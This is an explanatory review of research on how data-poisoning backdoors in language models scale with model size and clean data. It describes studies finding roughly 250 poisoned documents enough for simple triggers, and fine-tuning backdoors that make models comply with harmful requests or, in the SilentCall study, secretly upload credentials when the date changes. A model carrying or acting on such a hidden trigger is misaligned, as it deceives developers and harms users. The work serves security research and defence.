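# How data poisoning vulnerability scales with model size and training set size

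## What is data poisoning, and what does it mean to ask how it scales?

In a data poisoning attack, someone plants or alters some of a model's training data so that the trained model does something its developer did not intend. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, are an obvious target because their developers gather training text from the open web, where anyone can publish. Developers want to know how much planted text an attack requires, and whether that amount rises as models and their training sets grow.

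### How a language model learns

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine these probabilities, and current models have billions of them. During training, software feeds the model a batch of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that makes those tokens more probable. One such update of all the parameters is called a gradient step.

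*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) includes experiments on a 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, an open family of research models. The model's original training took 143,000 steps, each on 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, for a total of about 300 billion tokens. A document directly affects the model only in the steps whose batches contain it, so 250 documents scattered through that run would appear in roughly 250 of the 143,000 steps.

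*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) divides training into two stages. The first and larger stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, mostly from the web, and acquires its general abilities. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or agent. It usually includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's outputs and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

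### Poisoned documents, backdoors and triggers

An attacker can poison the training data at either stage. A poisoned document is a training text that an attacker wrote or altered to change what the model learns. In fine-tuning, it is usually called a poisoned example. Clean data is all the training data that the attacker did not write or alter.

Most of the research on scaling concerns backdoors. A backdoor makes a model show a target behaviour, which the attacker chooses, only when a trigger is present. The trigger is a string or some other feature of the input. Poisoning can also work without a trigger. Zhang and colleagues, for example, planted documents that made models favour one product over a rival for every user who asked. Backdoors are harder to notice, since a developer who tests the model on ordinary inputs will find nothing wrong.

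Souly and colleagues built a harmless backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German when the prompt contains a trigger, a short phrase that would hardly ever appear in ordinary text. Given the prompt "The library opens at nine and", a model with this backdoor might continue "closes at six on weekdays". If the trigger is added to the prompt, the same model might continue "schließt werktags um sechs".

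The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. If 90 of 100 triggered prompts produce German, the ASR is 90%. Souly and colleagues also checked that the model stayed in English when the prompt contained no trigger or only a similar phrase. For backdoors that make a model produce gibberish, researchers often measure perplexity instead, which rises as text becomes less predictable. Zhang and colleagues counted an output as gibberish if its perplexity under a separate model exceeded 100, which loosely means that the average token had a probability below 1%.

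### Model size, clean data and poison count

Three quantities matter for scaling: the number of parameters (N); the number of training tokens (D), nearly all of which are clean; and the poison count, which is the number of poisoned documents the model trains on. The poison rate, by contrast, is poisoned data as a share of all training data, so it falls whenever the developer adds clean text, even if the attacker's documents stay the same. The rate also depends on whether it is measured in documents or tokens. If 1% of the documents in a corpus are poisoned and each is half the average length, the poison rate is 1% of documents but only 0.5% of tokens.

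N and D usually grow together. A developer with a fixed budget of computing power can spend it on a larger model or on more text, and Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, set out to find the best split. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. One of their three methods was to fit the final loss, a measure of the model's error in predicting text, with the formula

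L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the error that even an ideal predictor would make. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the training text grows. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so at a fixed compute budget more parameters mean fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where one per cent more parameters and one per cent more tokens would reduce it equally, that is, where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The fitted exponents α and β are nearly equal, so the best ratio D/N is nearly the same at every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that with both exponents near 0.35 and B about 2.85 times A, the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter.

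The rule takes its name from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test their prediction. It outperformed Gopher, which was four times its size and was trained with the same computing power on far less text. A model is Chinchilla-optimal if its developer trained it on about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the optimum at 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 21.2 trillion for one with 1 trillion. The ratio is less certain than the principle that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other groups reproduced the equal growth, but that the best ratio seems to be lower when the data are of higher quality.

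For anyone studying poisoning, equal growth is a nuisance. Under the rule, a 13-billion-parameter model trains on more than 20 times as much text as a 600-million-parameter one, so a difference in vulnerability between them could come from the size or from the data. Finding no difference is ambiguous too. More clean data might dilute the poison while a larger model learns from fewer examples, and the effects could cancel. Suppose, as a simple model, that the poison count an attacker needs is

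k = c × D^a / N^b

where a expresses how strongly clean data dilutes the poison and b how much more readily a larger model learns from it. If D is always 20 times N, then k varies as N^(a−b). An experiment that finds the same k at every size therefore shows that a equals b. It cannot show whether both are zero or both are one.

This matters in practice because many developers deliberately train on more text than the Chinchilla ratio calls for. They do so, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, to get a smaller model that is cheap to run. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) says that the open model OLMo-7B was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, 17.5 times its Chinchilla amount, and that Meta's Llama 3 70B was reportedly trained on 15 trillion, more than 10 times its Chinchilla amount. If a and b are both zero, the additional text gives these models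 no protection. If both are one, an attacker would need 17.5 times as many poisoned documents against OLMo-7B as against a Chinchilla-optimal model of the same size.

Separating the effects of model size and training set size requires holding one of them fixed. Zhang and colleagues isolated model size by training all their models, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens. But on a corpus of fixed size, the poison rate and the poison count rise and fall together (here, 0.1% is always 100 million tokens), so these experiments can't show which of the two determines the outcome. Souly and colleagues kept the poison count fixed and varied the amount of clean data for a given model size, training 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half, one and two times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text.

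### A constant rate or a constant count

Two rival hypotheses describe how much poisoned data an attacker needs as the training set grows. One is that the required poison rate is constant, so the attacker must supply a fixed share of the training data, and doubling the clean data doubles the number of poisoned documents needed. The other is that the required poison count is constant, so the same number of poisoned documents is enough however much clean data there is.

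In a large corpus, poisoning a fixed percentage of tokens can take far more poisoned text than inserting a fixed number of documents. A Chinchilla-optimal corpus for a 13-billion-parameter model has 260 billion tokens, so an attacker would have to place 260 million poisoned tokens to reach a rate of 0.1%. The poisoned documents in the main experiments of Souly and colleagues averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens, about 1/600 as many.

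That comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because Zhang and colleagues chose a poisoning rate of 0.1% for most of their experiments, and it was not the lowest rate that could work. A fairer comparison starts both hypotheses from the same point. Suppose 250 documents are just enough to plant a backdoor in a 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens. The fourth column of the table gives the number of documents an attacker would need at larger scales if the required rate stayed the same. If the required count stayed the same instead, the attacker would need 250 documents in every row, and the last column gives their shrinking share of the training tokens.

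| Model size | Training tokens | Documents needed at 0.1% of tokens | Documents needed at the smallest model's rate | 250 documents as a share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 23,800 | about 830 | 0.00105% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,300 | about 2,900 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | about 5,400 | 0.00016% |
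| 70 billion (Llama 3) | 15 trillion | about 8.9 million | about 312,500 | 0.0000028% |

Even from a shared starting point, the two predictions differ by a factor of more than 20 at 13 billion parameters and by a factor of 1,250 on a corpus the size of Llama 3's, about 15 trillion tokens. The required count could also fall between them. If it grew with the square root of the corpus size, for instance, the attacker would need about 1,200 documents at 13 billion parameters and about 8,800 for the Llama 3-sized corpus.

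### Why earlier work used percentages

Researchers were stating an attacker's budget as a percentage before large language models existed. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) described poisoning as a game in which the defender starts with n clean data points and the attacker adds εn poisoned ones, where the fraction ε represents the attacker's resources. In one of its experiments, adding 3% poisoned data to a set of film reviews raised a classifier's error from 12% to 23%. A fraction suits this kind of theory because training there means minimising total error over all the data, and the poison's effect depends on its weight relative to the clean points. For a single data set of fixed size, a percentage also converts directly into a count, so stating the budget as a percentage loses no information.

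In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) tested attacks on image classifiers, holding the poison rate at 1% while varying the size of the training set. Success rates changed with no consistent trend across attacks, and they concluded that a percentage alone does not make results on different data sets comparable. Researchers still commonly use percentages. For example, *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which studies poisoning in models that write out their reasoning before they answer, reports that attack success rises from 0% on clean data to over 80% when 2% of the data is poisoned.

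Measuring poison as a percentage of pretraining data made large models look safer than small ones. Zhang and colleagues allow the attacker to poison 0.1% of the corpus, which for Llama 3 would be 15 billion tokens. Few attackers could place that much text, so if the required percentage were constant, most would be unable to poison the largest models. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the 2025 study jointly with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, called the percentage assumption unrealistic because it leads to experiments with volumes of poison that would probably never exist in reality. If a fixed number such as 250 documents is enough, as Souly and colleagues report for models of up to 13 billion parameters, a larger corpus helps the attacker, because it draws on more places where someone could plant those documents.

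## Does a pretraining backdoor need a share of the corpus or a number of documents?

To test directly whether a backdoor needs a constant rate or a constant count of poisoned documents, Souly and colleagues (2025) planted the same number in corpora of very different sizes and trained a model on each. They describe these as the largest experiments on poisoned pretraining to date. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and each was trained from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents in the corpus and at none with 100.

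### The 72 models

To separate the effect of clean data from that of model size, Souly and colleagues also trained 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on double the usual amount of text, which brought the experiment to eight pairings of model and corpus. They poisoned each pairing at three levels (100, 250 and 500 documents) and repeated every run with three random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made in training, to see how much the outcome varied by chance. This made 72 models in total.

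Only the two smallest model sizes were trained on extra corpora, probably because larger models take much more compute. By the 6ND rule, a single run at 13 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, more than all 54 runs at the two smallest sizes combined.

The poisoned documents were scattered randomly through each corpus, so halfway through a run with 250 of them, a model of any size has trained on about 125. By then the Chinchilla-optimal 600-million-parameter model has processed 6 billion tokens and the 13-billion-parameter model 130 billion. If clean text diluted the poison and model size itself had no effect, the backdoor should be much weaker in the larger model at that point.

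### Gibberish as a target behaviour

The backdoor in these runs makes a model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The model learns this from poisoned documents in which random text follows the trigger. Zhang and colleagues had already used this backdoor, calling it a "denial-of-service attack". Anthropic suggests that someone could, for example, place the trigger on a website so that models become useless whenever they retrieve its pages.

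Gibberish is useful to researchers mainly because they can measure it before any post-training, which is not true of most backdoors that people worry about. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can't be detected during pretraining, because the model has not yet learned to refuse and will continue a harmful request with harmful text with or without the trigger. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code is hard to measure reliably until someone has fine-tuned the model for coding. Gibberish is easy to tell from ordinary output, so Souly and colleagues could test each model at regular intervals and see roughly when it learned the backdoor.

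Their measure was perplexity. Suppose a text has n tokens, and a model gives them the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, each calculated from the tokens before it. The perplexity of the text is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

which is the same as one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. For a text of two tokens with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. The model is then, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

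For each test, the models continued 300 excerpts of ordinary text, once with the trigger appended and once without. Souly and colleagues compared the average perplexity of the two sets and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. They chose that threshold by judgement rather than theory, because the text was noticeably degraded by then. The threshold isn't lenient, since a rise of 50 at least doubles the perplexity of continuations without the trigger, which in Anthropic's published charts is about 25 to 50 at 600 million parameters and about 30 or less at the larger sizes.

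### What 100, 250 and 500 documents did

By the end of training, both 250 and 500 poisoned documents had raised perplexity after the trigger by more than 200 at all four model sizes. With 100 documents, this rise did not occur in any of the eight pairings. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives the following poison rates.

| Model size | Training tokens | 100 documents as a share of tokens (attack failed) | 250 documents as a share of tokens (attack worked) |
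|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.0028% | 0.0070% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 0.0007% | 0.00175% |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 0.00084% | 0.0021% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00042% | 0.00105% |
| 2 billion | 80 billion | 0.00021% | 0.00053% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.00012% | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00006% | 0.00016% |

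This pattern rules out a constant required poisoning rate. At 600 million parameters, a rate of 0.0028% failed on the smallest corpus, while a rate of 0.00175% worked on the largest. The same happened at 2 billion parameters, where 0.00084% failed and 0.00053% worked. The rate that worked at 13 billion parameters is about one seventeenth of the highest rate that failed at 600 million.

At both ends of the Chinchilla-optimal range, 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough, so the required count cannot have changed by more than a factor of 2.5 while model and corpus both grew by a factor of almost 22. In the simple model k = c × D^a / N^b, a and b therefore differ by less than about 0.3. If the required count grew with the square root of the corpus, it would have risen by a factor of 4.7, so the results rule out that growth rate over this range, at least for this behaviour.

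They are weaker evidence about a and b separately. The runs on half and double the usual text use the same model but differ fourfold in clean data. If the required number of poisoned documents grew in proportion to the corpus (a = 1), it would have quadrupled between these runs, but it rose by a factor of less than 2.5. If a were 0.5, the number would only have doubled, for example from 110 documents to 220, and testing three poison counts is too few to detect that.

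A run with 500 poisoned documents passes through every smaller count, so its test results during training indicate roughly how many the model had trained on when it began to produce gibberish. In Anthropic's charts for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, perplexity after the trigger stays low until the model has trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, then climbs steeply. The climb began about a quarter of the way through the 500-document runs and nearly halfway through the 250-document runs. By then the models in the 250-document runs had trained on roughly twice as much clean text, which made little difference to the number of poisoned documents needed.

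The same pattern holds for the smaller models when the size of their corpus changes. The steep climb comes at roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents at 600 million parameters and about 100 to 200 at 2 billion, whether the corpus is half-sized, normal or doubled. Clean data therefore seems to dilute this backdoor very little, and a is probably much closer to zero than the three poison counts alone would establish. If a is small, b must be fairly small too, so the larger models in this experiment cannot have needed dramatically fewer documents than the smaller ones.

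"Near-constant", the term in the paper's title, is more accurate than "constant" because the smallest model doesn't quite fit the pattern. With 250 documents, it began to climb only about 75% of the way through training, compared with 45% for the 2-billion-parameter model and 55% to 60% for the two largest. Its final rise was also smaller, at about 240, while the others ended above 400. With 500 documents the differences disappear, and all four sizes climb together between about 25% and 55% of training and finish with rises of roughly 355 to 460. At 250 documents, the smallest model learned slowest even though it trained on the least clean text, which is the opposite of what dilution would produce. But the 2-billion-parameter model learned faster than either of the larger ones, and three seeds per setting are too few to infer a trend from the order.

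The experiment doesn't show whether the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or the number of poisoned tokens. All the poisoned documents came from the same recipe and had the same average length, so the two counts always rose together. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could be sure of getting one page into the training data could simply make that page longer, but the experiment doesn't show whether one enormous page would be as effective as 250 short ones.

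### Objections to the gibberish result

Gibberish is an easy target because almost any sequence of random tokens will do, so the model only has to stop writing sensibly rather than learn a particular response. Souly and colleagues acknowledge this and class gibberish among the trivial cases in which the trigger makes the model's normal output collapse. Anthropic adds that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that tamper with code or bypass safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the planted behaviour was not data theft and that the largest model was far below frontier size. It concludes that the result makes poisoning of the data pipeline more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex data-stealing behaviour in a frontier model.

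An average rise in perplexity also does not show how many of the 300 prompts the backdoor worked on. A rise of 240 could mean moderate gibberish on nearly all prompts, or extreme gibberish on some and normal text on the rest. A direct attack success rate would distinguish the two.

Testing only three poison counts also leaves the minimum imprecise. The learning curves help, but training on 125 poisoned documents by the midpoint of a longer run is not quite equivalent to a complete run with 125. The model's updates usually shrink as training goes on, and a model trained on 125 poisoned documents early in a run may later forget them. The minimum for a complete run is between 100 and 250, and nobody has published a finer search.

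Finally, the poison was spread evenly at random. This is a sensible default because developers generally shuffle their data, but a real attacker's pages might share a website or a date and end up in the same part of the corpus. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that many developers now also add a "midtraining" phase that gives more weight to high-quality text, and it is unknown how poison behaves there. A model trained this way might be exposed to most of the poison early in training, with hardly any late.

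### The switch from English to German

The second pretraining experiment in the paper addresses some of these objections. It uses the backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, so the trigger now has to produce fluent text in another language, whereas before it only had to disrupt the output. The result is also easy to score by checking whether the continuation is in German. Souly and colleagues argue that this score depends little on how capable the model is. That is an advantage over grading the harmfulness of answers, where a more capable model can get a higher grade simply by giving better answers.

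Training many models from scratch would have been expensive, so the researchers resumed training Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model from a checkpoint, a copy saved during its original training. The Pythia project publishes these checkpoints with the state of the training software, so the researchers could continue almost exactly as the original run had. They started from the halfway point, 71,000 steps in, and trained on a mix of clean and poisoned passages, with 0.1% to 5% of them poisoned. The paper reports the length of these runs as 100 steps in its methods section and 300 in its results.

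The total amount of training was the same at every poisoning rate, so a run at 5% included 50 times as many poisoned passages as a run at 0.1%. Comparing only the finished models would not have separated the effect of the rate from the effect of the number of poisoned passages, which was the problem with the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Souly and colleagues avoided it by testing the models repeatedly during training and comparing them after equal numbers of poisoned passages. With 1,024 passages per step, a model reaches its 300th poisoned passage after about 6 steps at a rate of 5%, and after about 293 steps at 0.1%. At that point, the 0.1% model has been trained on about 50 times as much clean text as the 5% model.

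Attack success rate was similar across the range of poisoning rates once the models had trained on the same number of poisoned passages. If the rate mattered, the lower-rate runs should have had lower success at the same count. The backdoor was also precise, because the models kept writing English when the trigger was absent and usually did so when a phrase only resembled it.

The result answers much of the objection that gibberish is too easy, because the number of poisoned documents also matters for a behaviour with a specific form. But switching language is still one fixed response to one fixed phrase, and most of the behaviours that worry security researchers depend on context. The German test also removes the doubt about averages, since it measures ASR directly, and it gives a continuous curve instead of results at three poison counts. That curve cannot refine the figure of 250, however,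 because it comes from a different model and a different backdoor.

The experiments only partly address the objection about random spread. The experimenters controlled how many poisoned passages went into a batch and how often poisoned batches appeared. The total number of poisoned passages remained the main factor, although models needed more of them when they were concentrated in a few batches. However, all the poison still arrived within one short stretch of training.

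The German test also has limits. Even 300 steps are only about 0.2% of Pythia's full schedule, or some 630 million tokens, so the fiftyfold difference in clean text is small in absolute terms. A run at a 0.1% poisoning rate ends after about 300 poisoned passages, so the full range of rates can be compared only up to that count. That rate is also far above those that worked in the models trained from scratch. In a further test that partly addresses these limits, the experimenters fed fully poisoned batches to Pythia checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and near the end. All three learned the switch after about four batches, and the amount of clean text they had already been trained on made no visible difference.

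The two experiments make up for each other's weaknesses fairly well. The models trained from scratch cover a wide range of sizes and corpora, but with a crude target behaviour and few poison counts. The Pythia runs use a better target behaviour and many poisoning rates, but only one model. In both, the backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus, and this result is unlikely to be an artefact of two different designs.

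### Evidence from other pretraining runs

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the 72-model experiment. The closest thing to a larger-scale test is *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of open French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining, one that switches the output from English to French and one that switches it to German. They used 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger and showed each sample to the model once. The UK AI Security Institute supplied the poisoned data, so the work is not wholly independent of the earlier study.

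The training sets contained 2 to 4 trillion tokens, so even the largest model was trained on at least 80 tokens per parameter, four times the Chinchilla ratio, and the smallest on more than 1,300. This is much closer to how developers train models for actual use. The French trigger worked in 91.2% of tests on the smallest model, 98.9% on the middle one and 99.3% on the largest. The German trigger worked in 89.6%, 98.3% and 99.0%, respectively.

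These figures show that a backdoor can survive dilution in trillions of tokens, but they are weak evidence that the required number of documents is constant, because the developers tried only one number, about a hundred times 250. If the required rate were constant at 250 documents per 12 billion tokens, as in the Chinchilla-optimal 600-million-parameter model, corpora of 2 to 4 trillion tokens would need about 42,000 to 83,000 documents. *Gaperon* used 25,600, which counts slightly against a constant rate, though the comparison is between different backdoors. If the required number grew with the square root of the corpus size, 4 trillion tokens would need about 4,600 documents, well below 25,600, so the result is also consistent with that kind of growth.

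The German half of the result is also in some doubt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which studies how the backdoors work inside the 8-billion-parameter model, reports inconsistent results with the German trigger and attributes them to the scarcity of German in the training data. Its experiments use the French trigger instead. A backdoor may be less reliable when the target behaviour depends on something the model barely learned from the clean data.

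Hu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2025 study, found that 250 documents were not always enough. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with 600 million to 4 billion parameters, then gave the models clean post-training to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They tested whether the trigger made an agent run a harmful command. With 250 poisoned documents in Chinchilla-optimal corpora, the attack never succeeded at any of the three model sizes they tried.

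This is not a failed replication, because the behaviour is harder, the test comes after several stages of post-training, and each of these low-count settings had only one run. The 250 documents may have been too few to teach the behaviour, or post-training may have erased what the model had learned. Either way, the figure of 250 applies to simple backdoors tested straight after pretraining and should not be quoted as the number needed for backdoors in general. The zeros also don't show whether a backdoor needs a fixed share of the corpus or a fixed number of documents, since the required number could be several thousand and still stay constant as the corpus grows.

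There is one kind of damage for which the poison rate clearly does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how corrupted training text affects a model's general quality, with no trigger involved. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the data contained poison, and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ. It roughly followed

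Δ ≈ C × ε^p

where ε is the share of training tokens that are poisoned, and C and p are fitted numbers that vary with model size and training time. Under this law, doubling the clean text while leaving the poison alone roughly halves ε and so shrinks the damage by a factor of about 2^p. A larger corpus does protect a model against general degradation, and an attacker who wanted to make a model worse at everything would have to keep pace with it. The poison rates in these experiments were also higher than those in studies of backdoors.

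Results also differ for backdoors planted during fine-tuning. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that the number of poisoned examples determines whether a backdoor works, while *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an attack whose success varies with the percentage of poisoned examples.

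## Does the count also decide success in fine-tuning?

In most fine-tuning experiments, as in pretraining, a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. The number needed ranges from two to about a thousand, depending on the model, the target behaviour and the particular examples.

Fine-tuning data sets often have only thousands of examples, so fifty poisoned ones can be a substantial share, such as 5% of 1,000. The model also already has the abilities the backdoor will use. A chat model can already write German, and it can often answer a harmful question that it has learned to refuse, so the poison only has to teach it when to do these things. The likely attacker is different too. Souly and colleagues suggest someone who infiltrates the contractors that supply fine-tuning data, though they note that researchers have studied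 the feasibility of this less than that of web poisoning.

### A hundred times more clean data

Souly and colleagues used fine-tuning to test a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, an effect they could not measure during pretraining. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on a mix of harmless instructions with ordinary answers, harmful questions with refusals, and poisoned examples that paired harmful questions containing the trigger with compliant answers. The model went through each data set once, with the poisoned examples shuffled among the rest.

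As the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples barely changed. The backdoor was also fairly precise. One model, trained on 100 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It behaved correctly on 93% of prompts with a phrase similar to the trigger and on every prompt with neither phrase.

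This experiment doesn't show whether a developer could suppress the backdoor by adding thousands more refusals, because the number of refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples. Only the number of harmless instructions grew independently, and those instructions have little to do with harmful questions.

The language-switching backdoor fills part of that gap. Souly and colleagues planted it in GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, using question-and-answer pairs. The poisoned pairs had the trigger in the question and an answer in German, while the clean pairs had answers in English. Every additional clean example therefore trained the model directly against answering questions in German.

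Data set size made little difference. With 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples in total, the attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples. If the attack had required a constant share of poisoned data, the largest set would have needed 5,000 to 9,000. However, most settings had only two or three runs, and many at the largest size had one, so a modest increase in the required number could have gone unnoticed.

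To estimate that increase, the researchers ran a program that searches for simple formulas that fit the data. For the language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo it found

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the size of the training set and β the number of poisoned examples. Solving for β shows that the number needed for a fixed ASR grows with log log n, which is extremely slow. For an ASR of 80%, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises it by about 17%. In the simple model k = c × D^a / N^b, that is equivalent to an exponent a of about 0.03 over this range. The formula shouldn't be used to extrapolate much further, since Souly and colleagues warn that many different functions fit equally well and that small changes to the data can produce a different one.

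GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests. OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so the cause could be the training method, the learning rate or model size. The number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as clean data grows, but it differs between models.

### Thresholds from 50 examples to 1,000

In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found a threshold close to that of the language switch, using poison that contained no harmful answers. They added a one-word trigger to harmful questions and paired each question with the single word "Sure". They also included an equal number of harmful questions with refusals, and filled the rest of the data set with harmless instructions. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on data sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

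The share of harmful questions containing the trigger that the models answered with "Sure" rose to nearly 100% between 20 and 50 poisoned examples. The models often went on to give a harmful answer, although they had seen no harmful answers during fine-tuning. The rate of harmful answers levelled off at 60% to 80% beyond about 50 poisoned examples. The threshold was similar for both model sizes and across the tenfold range of data set sizes.

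GPT-3.5-turbo had the same threshold for saying "Sure" but then stopped, so its rate of harmful answers stayed near zero. Tan and colleagues suggest that its more extensive safety training keeps agreement from leading to an answer. A simpler possibility is that it learned exactly what the poisoned examples demonstrated, since every one ended after "Sure". Fifty poisoned examples were therefore enough if success means saying "Sure", but 400, the most they tried on this model, were not enough if it means giving a harmful answer.

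The type of question in the poisoned examples also mattered. When Tan and colleagues removed all harmful questions from the training data and attached the trigger to harmless ones, the models needed about 150 poisoned examples before they reliably said "Sure" to harmful questions. Even then, the 1-billion-parameter Llama gave harmful answers to only about 20% of triggered questions, compared with about 5% without the trigger.

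The threshold in *SilentCall* is far higher. *SilentCall* targets an agent that carries out software tasks by issuing commands. Once the date shown to the agent reaches a chosen year, the agent adds a command that uploads the user's credentials and doesn't mention it in its written reply. Each poisoned conversation was a copy of a clean one with a later date and the upload command added.

To separate count from rate, the experimenters trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, 161 times. They used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and considered the backdoor installed if the ASR was at least 90%. In no run was it installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. When they grouped the runs by the share of poisoned data instead, the experimenters found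 no steady trend.

This is good evidence that the share doesn't determine success, but the clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. The threshold also isn't exact. At one combination of poisoned and clean data, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost identical training loss but ASRs from 23% to 99.7%. Near the threshold, the poison count determines the chance that a backdoor installs more than how strong it will be.

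| Study | Model | Target behaviour | Examples in training set | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | Switch to German | 1,000 to 100,000 | 50 to 90 |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama, 1 billion and 8 billion | Answer harmful questions | 1,000 to 10,000 | about 50 |
| *SilentCall* | Qwen3-4B | Upload credentials secretly | up to 6,362 | 750 at the very least, usually 1,000 or more |

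The difference of more than tenfold can't be attributed to the behaviour alone, because the models, training procedures and standards of success also differ. In addition, the *SilentCall* trigger is a change of date, which may be harder to detect than an unusual word.

In the *SilentCall* runs, the share of poisoned data did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. Among models that acquired the backdoor, 31 of the 36 trained on no more poisoned than clean examples issued the malicious command on at most 2% of untriggered requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. An attacker therefore needs enough poison to install the backdoor but not so much that the agent often uploads credentials without the trigger, and a larger clean data set raises that upper limit.

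### The same number of examples, chosen differently

In the experiments so far, nobody selected the poisoned examples for their effect. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) changed only which examples carried the poison, and kept the model, clean data, trigger, target behaviour and poison count fixed. Across three backdoors in Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

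The backdoors made the model refuse harmless requests, print a destructive command or agree to harmful requests. For each backdoor, the researchers had to choose a handful of examples from a pool of 800 or 900 candidates. There are about 10^21 ways to choose nine examples from 900, and measuring the strength of one set means fine-tuning a model on it. They therefore fine-tuned on a few hundred random sets, trained a small language model to predict a set's strength from its text, and used it to rank hundreds of thousands of other sets. They fine-tuned on only the most promising of these and added the results to the predictor's training data.

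In the full-scale version of the refusal backdoor, random sets of nine examples averaged an ASR of 20%, and the selected set reached 80%. The gains were smaller for the other two behaviours, from 29% to 69% for the command and from 34% to 58% for agreement with harmful requests.

The success of a poisoned set depends on how its examples work together, not only on their number or individual strength. In a smaller version of the refusal experiment, with four poisoned examples, the four that worked best individually produced an ASR of 49% together. Four copies of the single best example produced 0%. A set that the researchers built one example at a time, each time adding whichever example helped most, reached 76%.

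These tiny counts are not directly comparable with the thresholds of 50 or 1,000. Muhamed and colleagues trained for 50 or 100 passes over the data, so their model might train on each poisoned example 100 times, whereas the Llama models in the other two count experiments trained on each one once. Muhamed and colleagues also chose the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any noticeable effect, and the choice of examples should matter most when there are so few. In a random draw of 250 documents, strong and weak ones would probably average out more. A threshold measured with random examples therefore reflects their average strength, and may overstate how many a careful attacker needs.

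Such an attacker also needs to know something about the victim model. Muhamed and colleagues tried the sets selected for Llama-3-8B on nine other models, where selection helped much less reliably. The sets beat random ones on six of the nine models for two of the behaviours and on four for the third.

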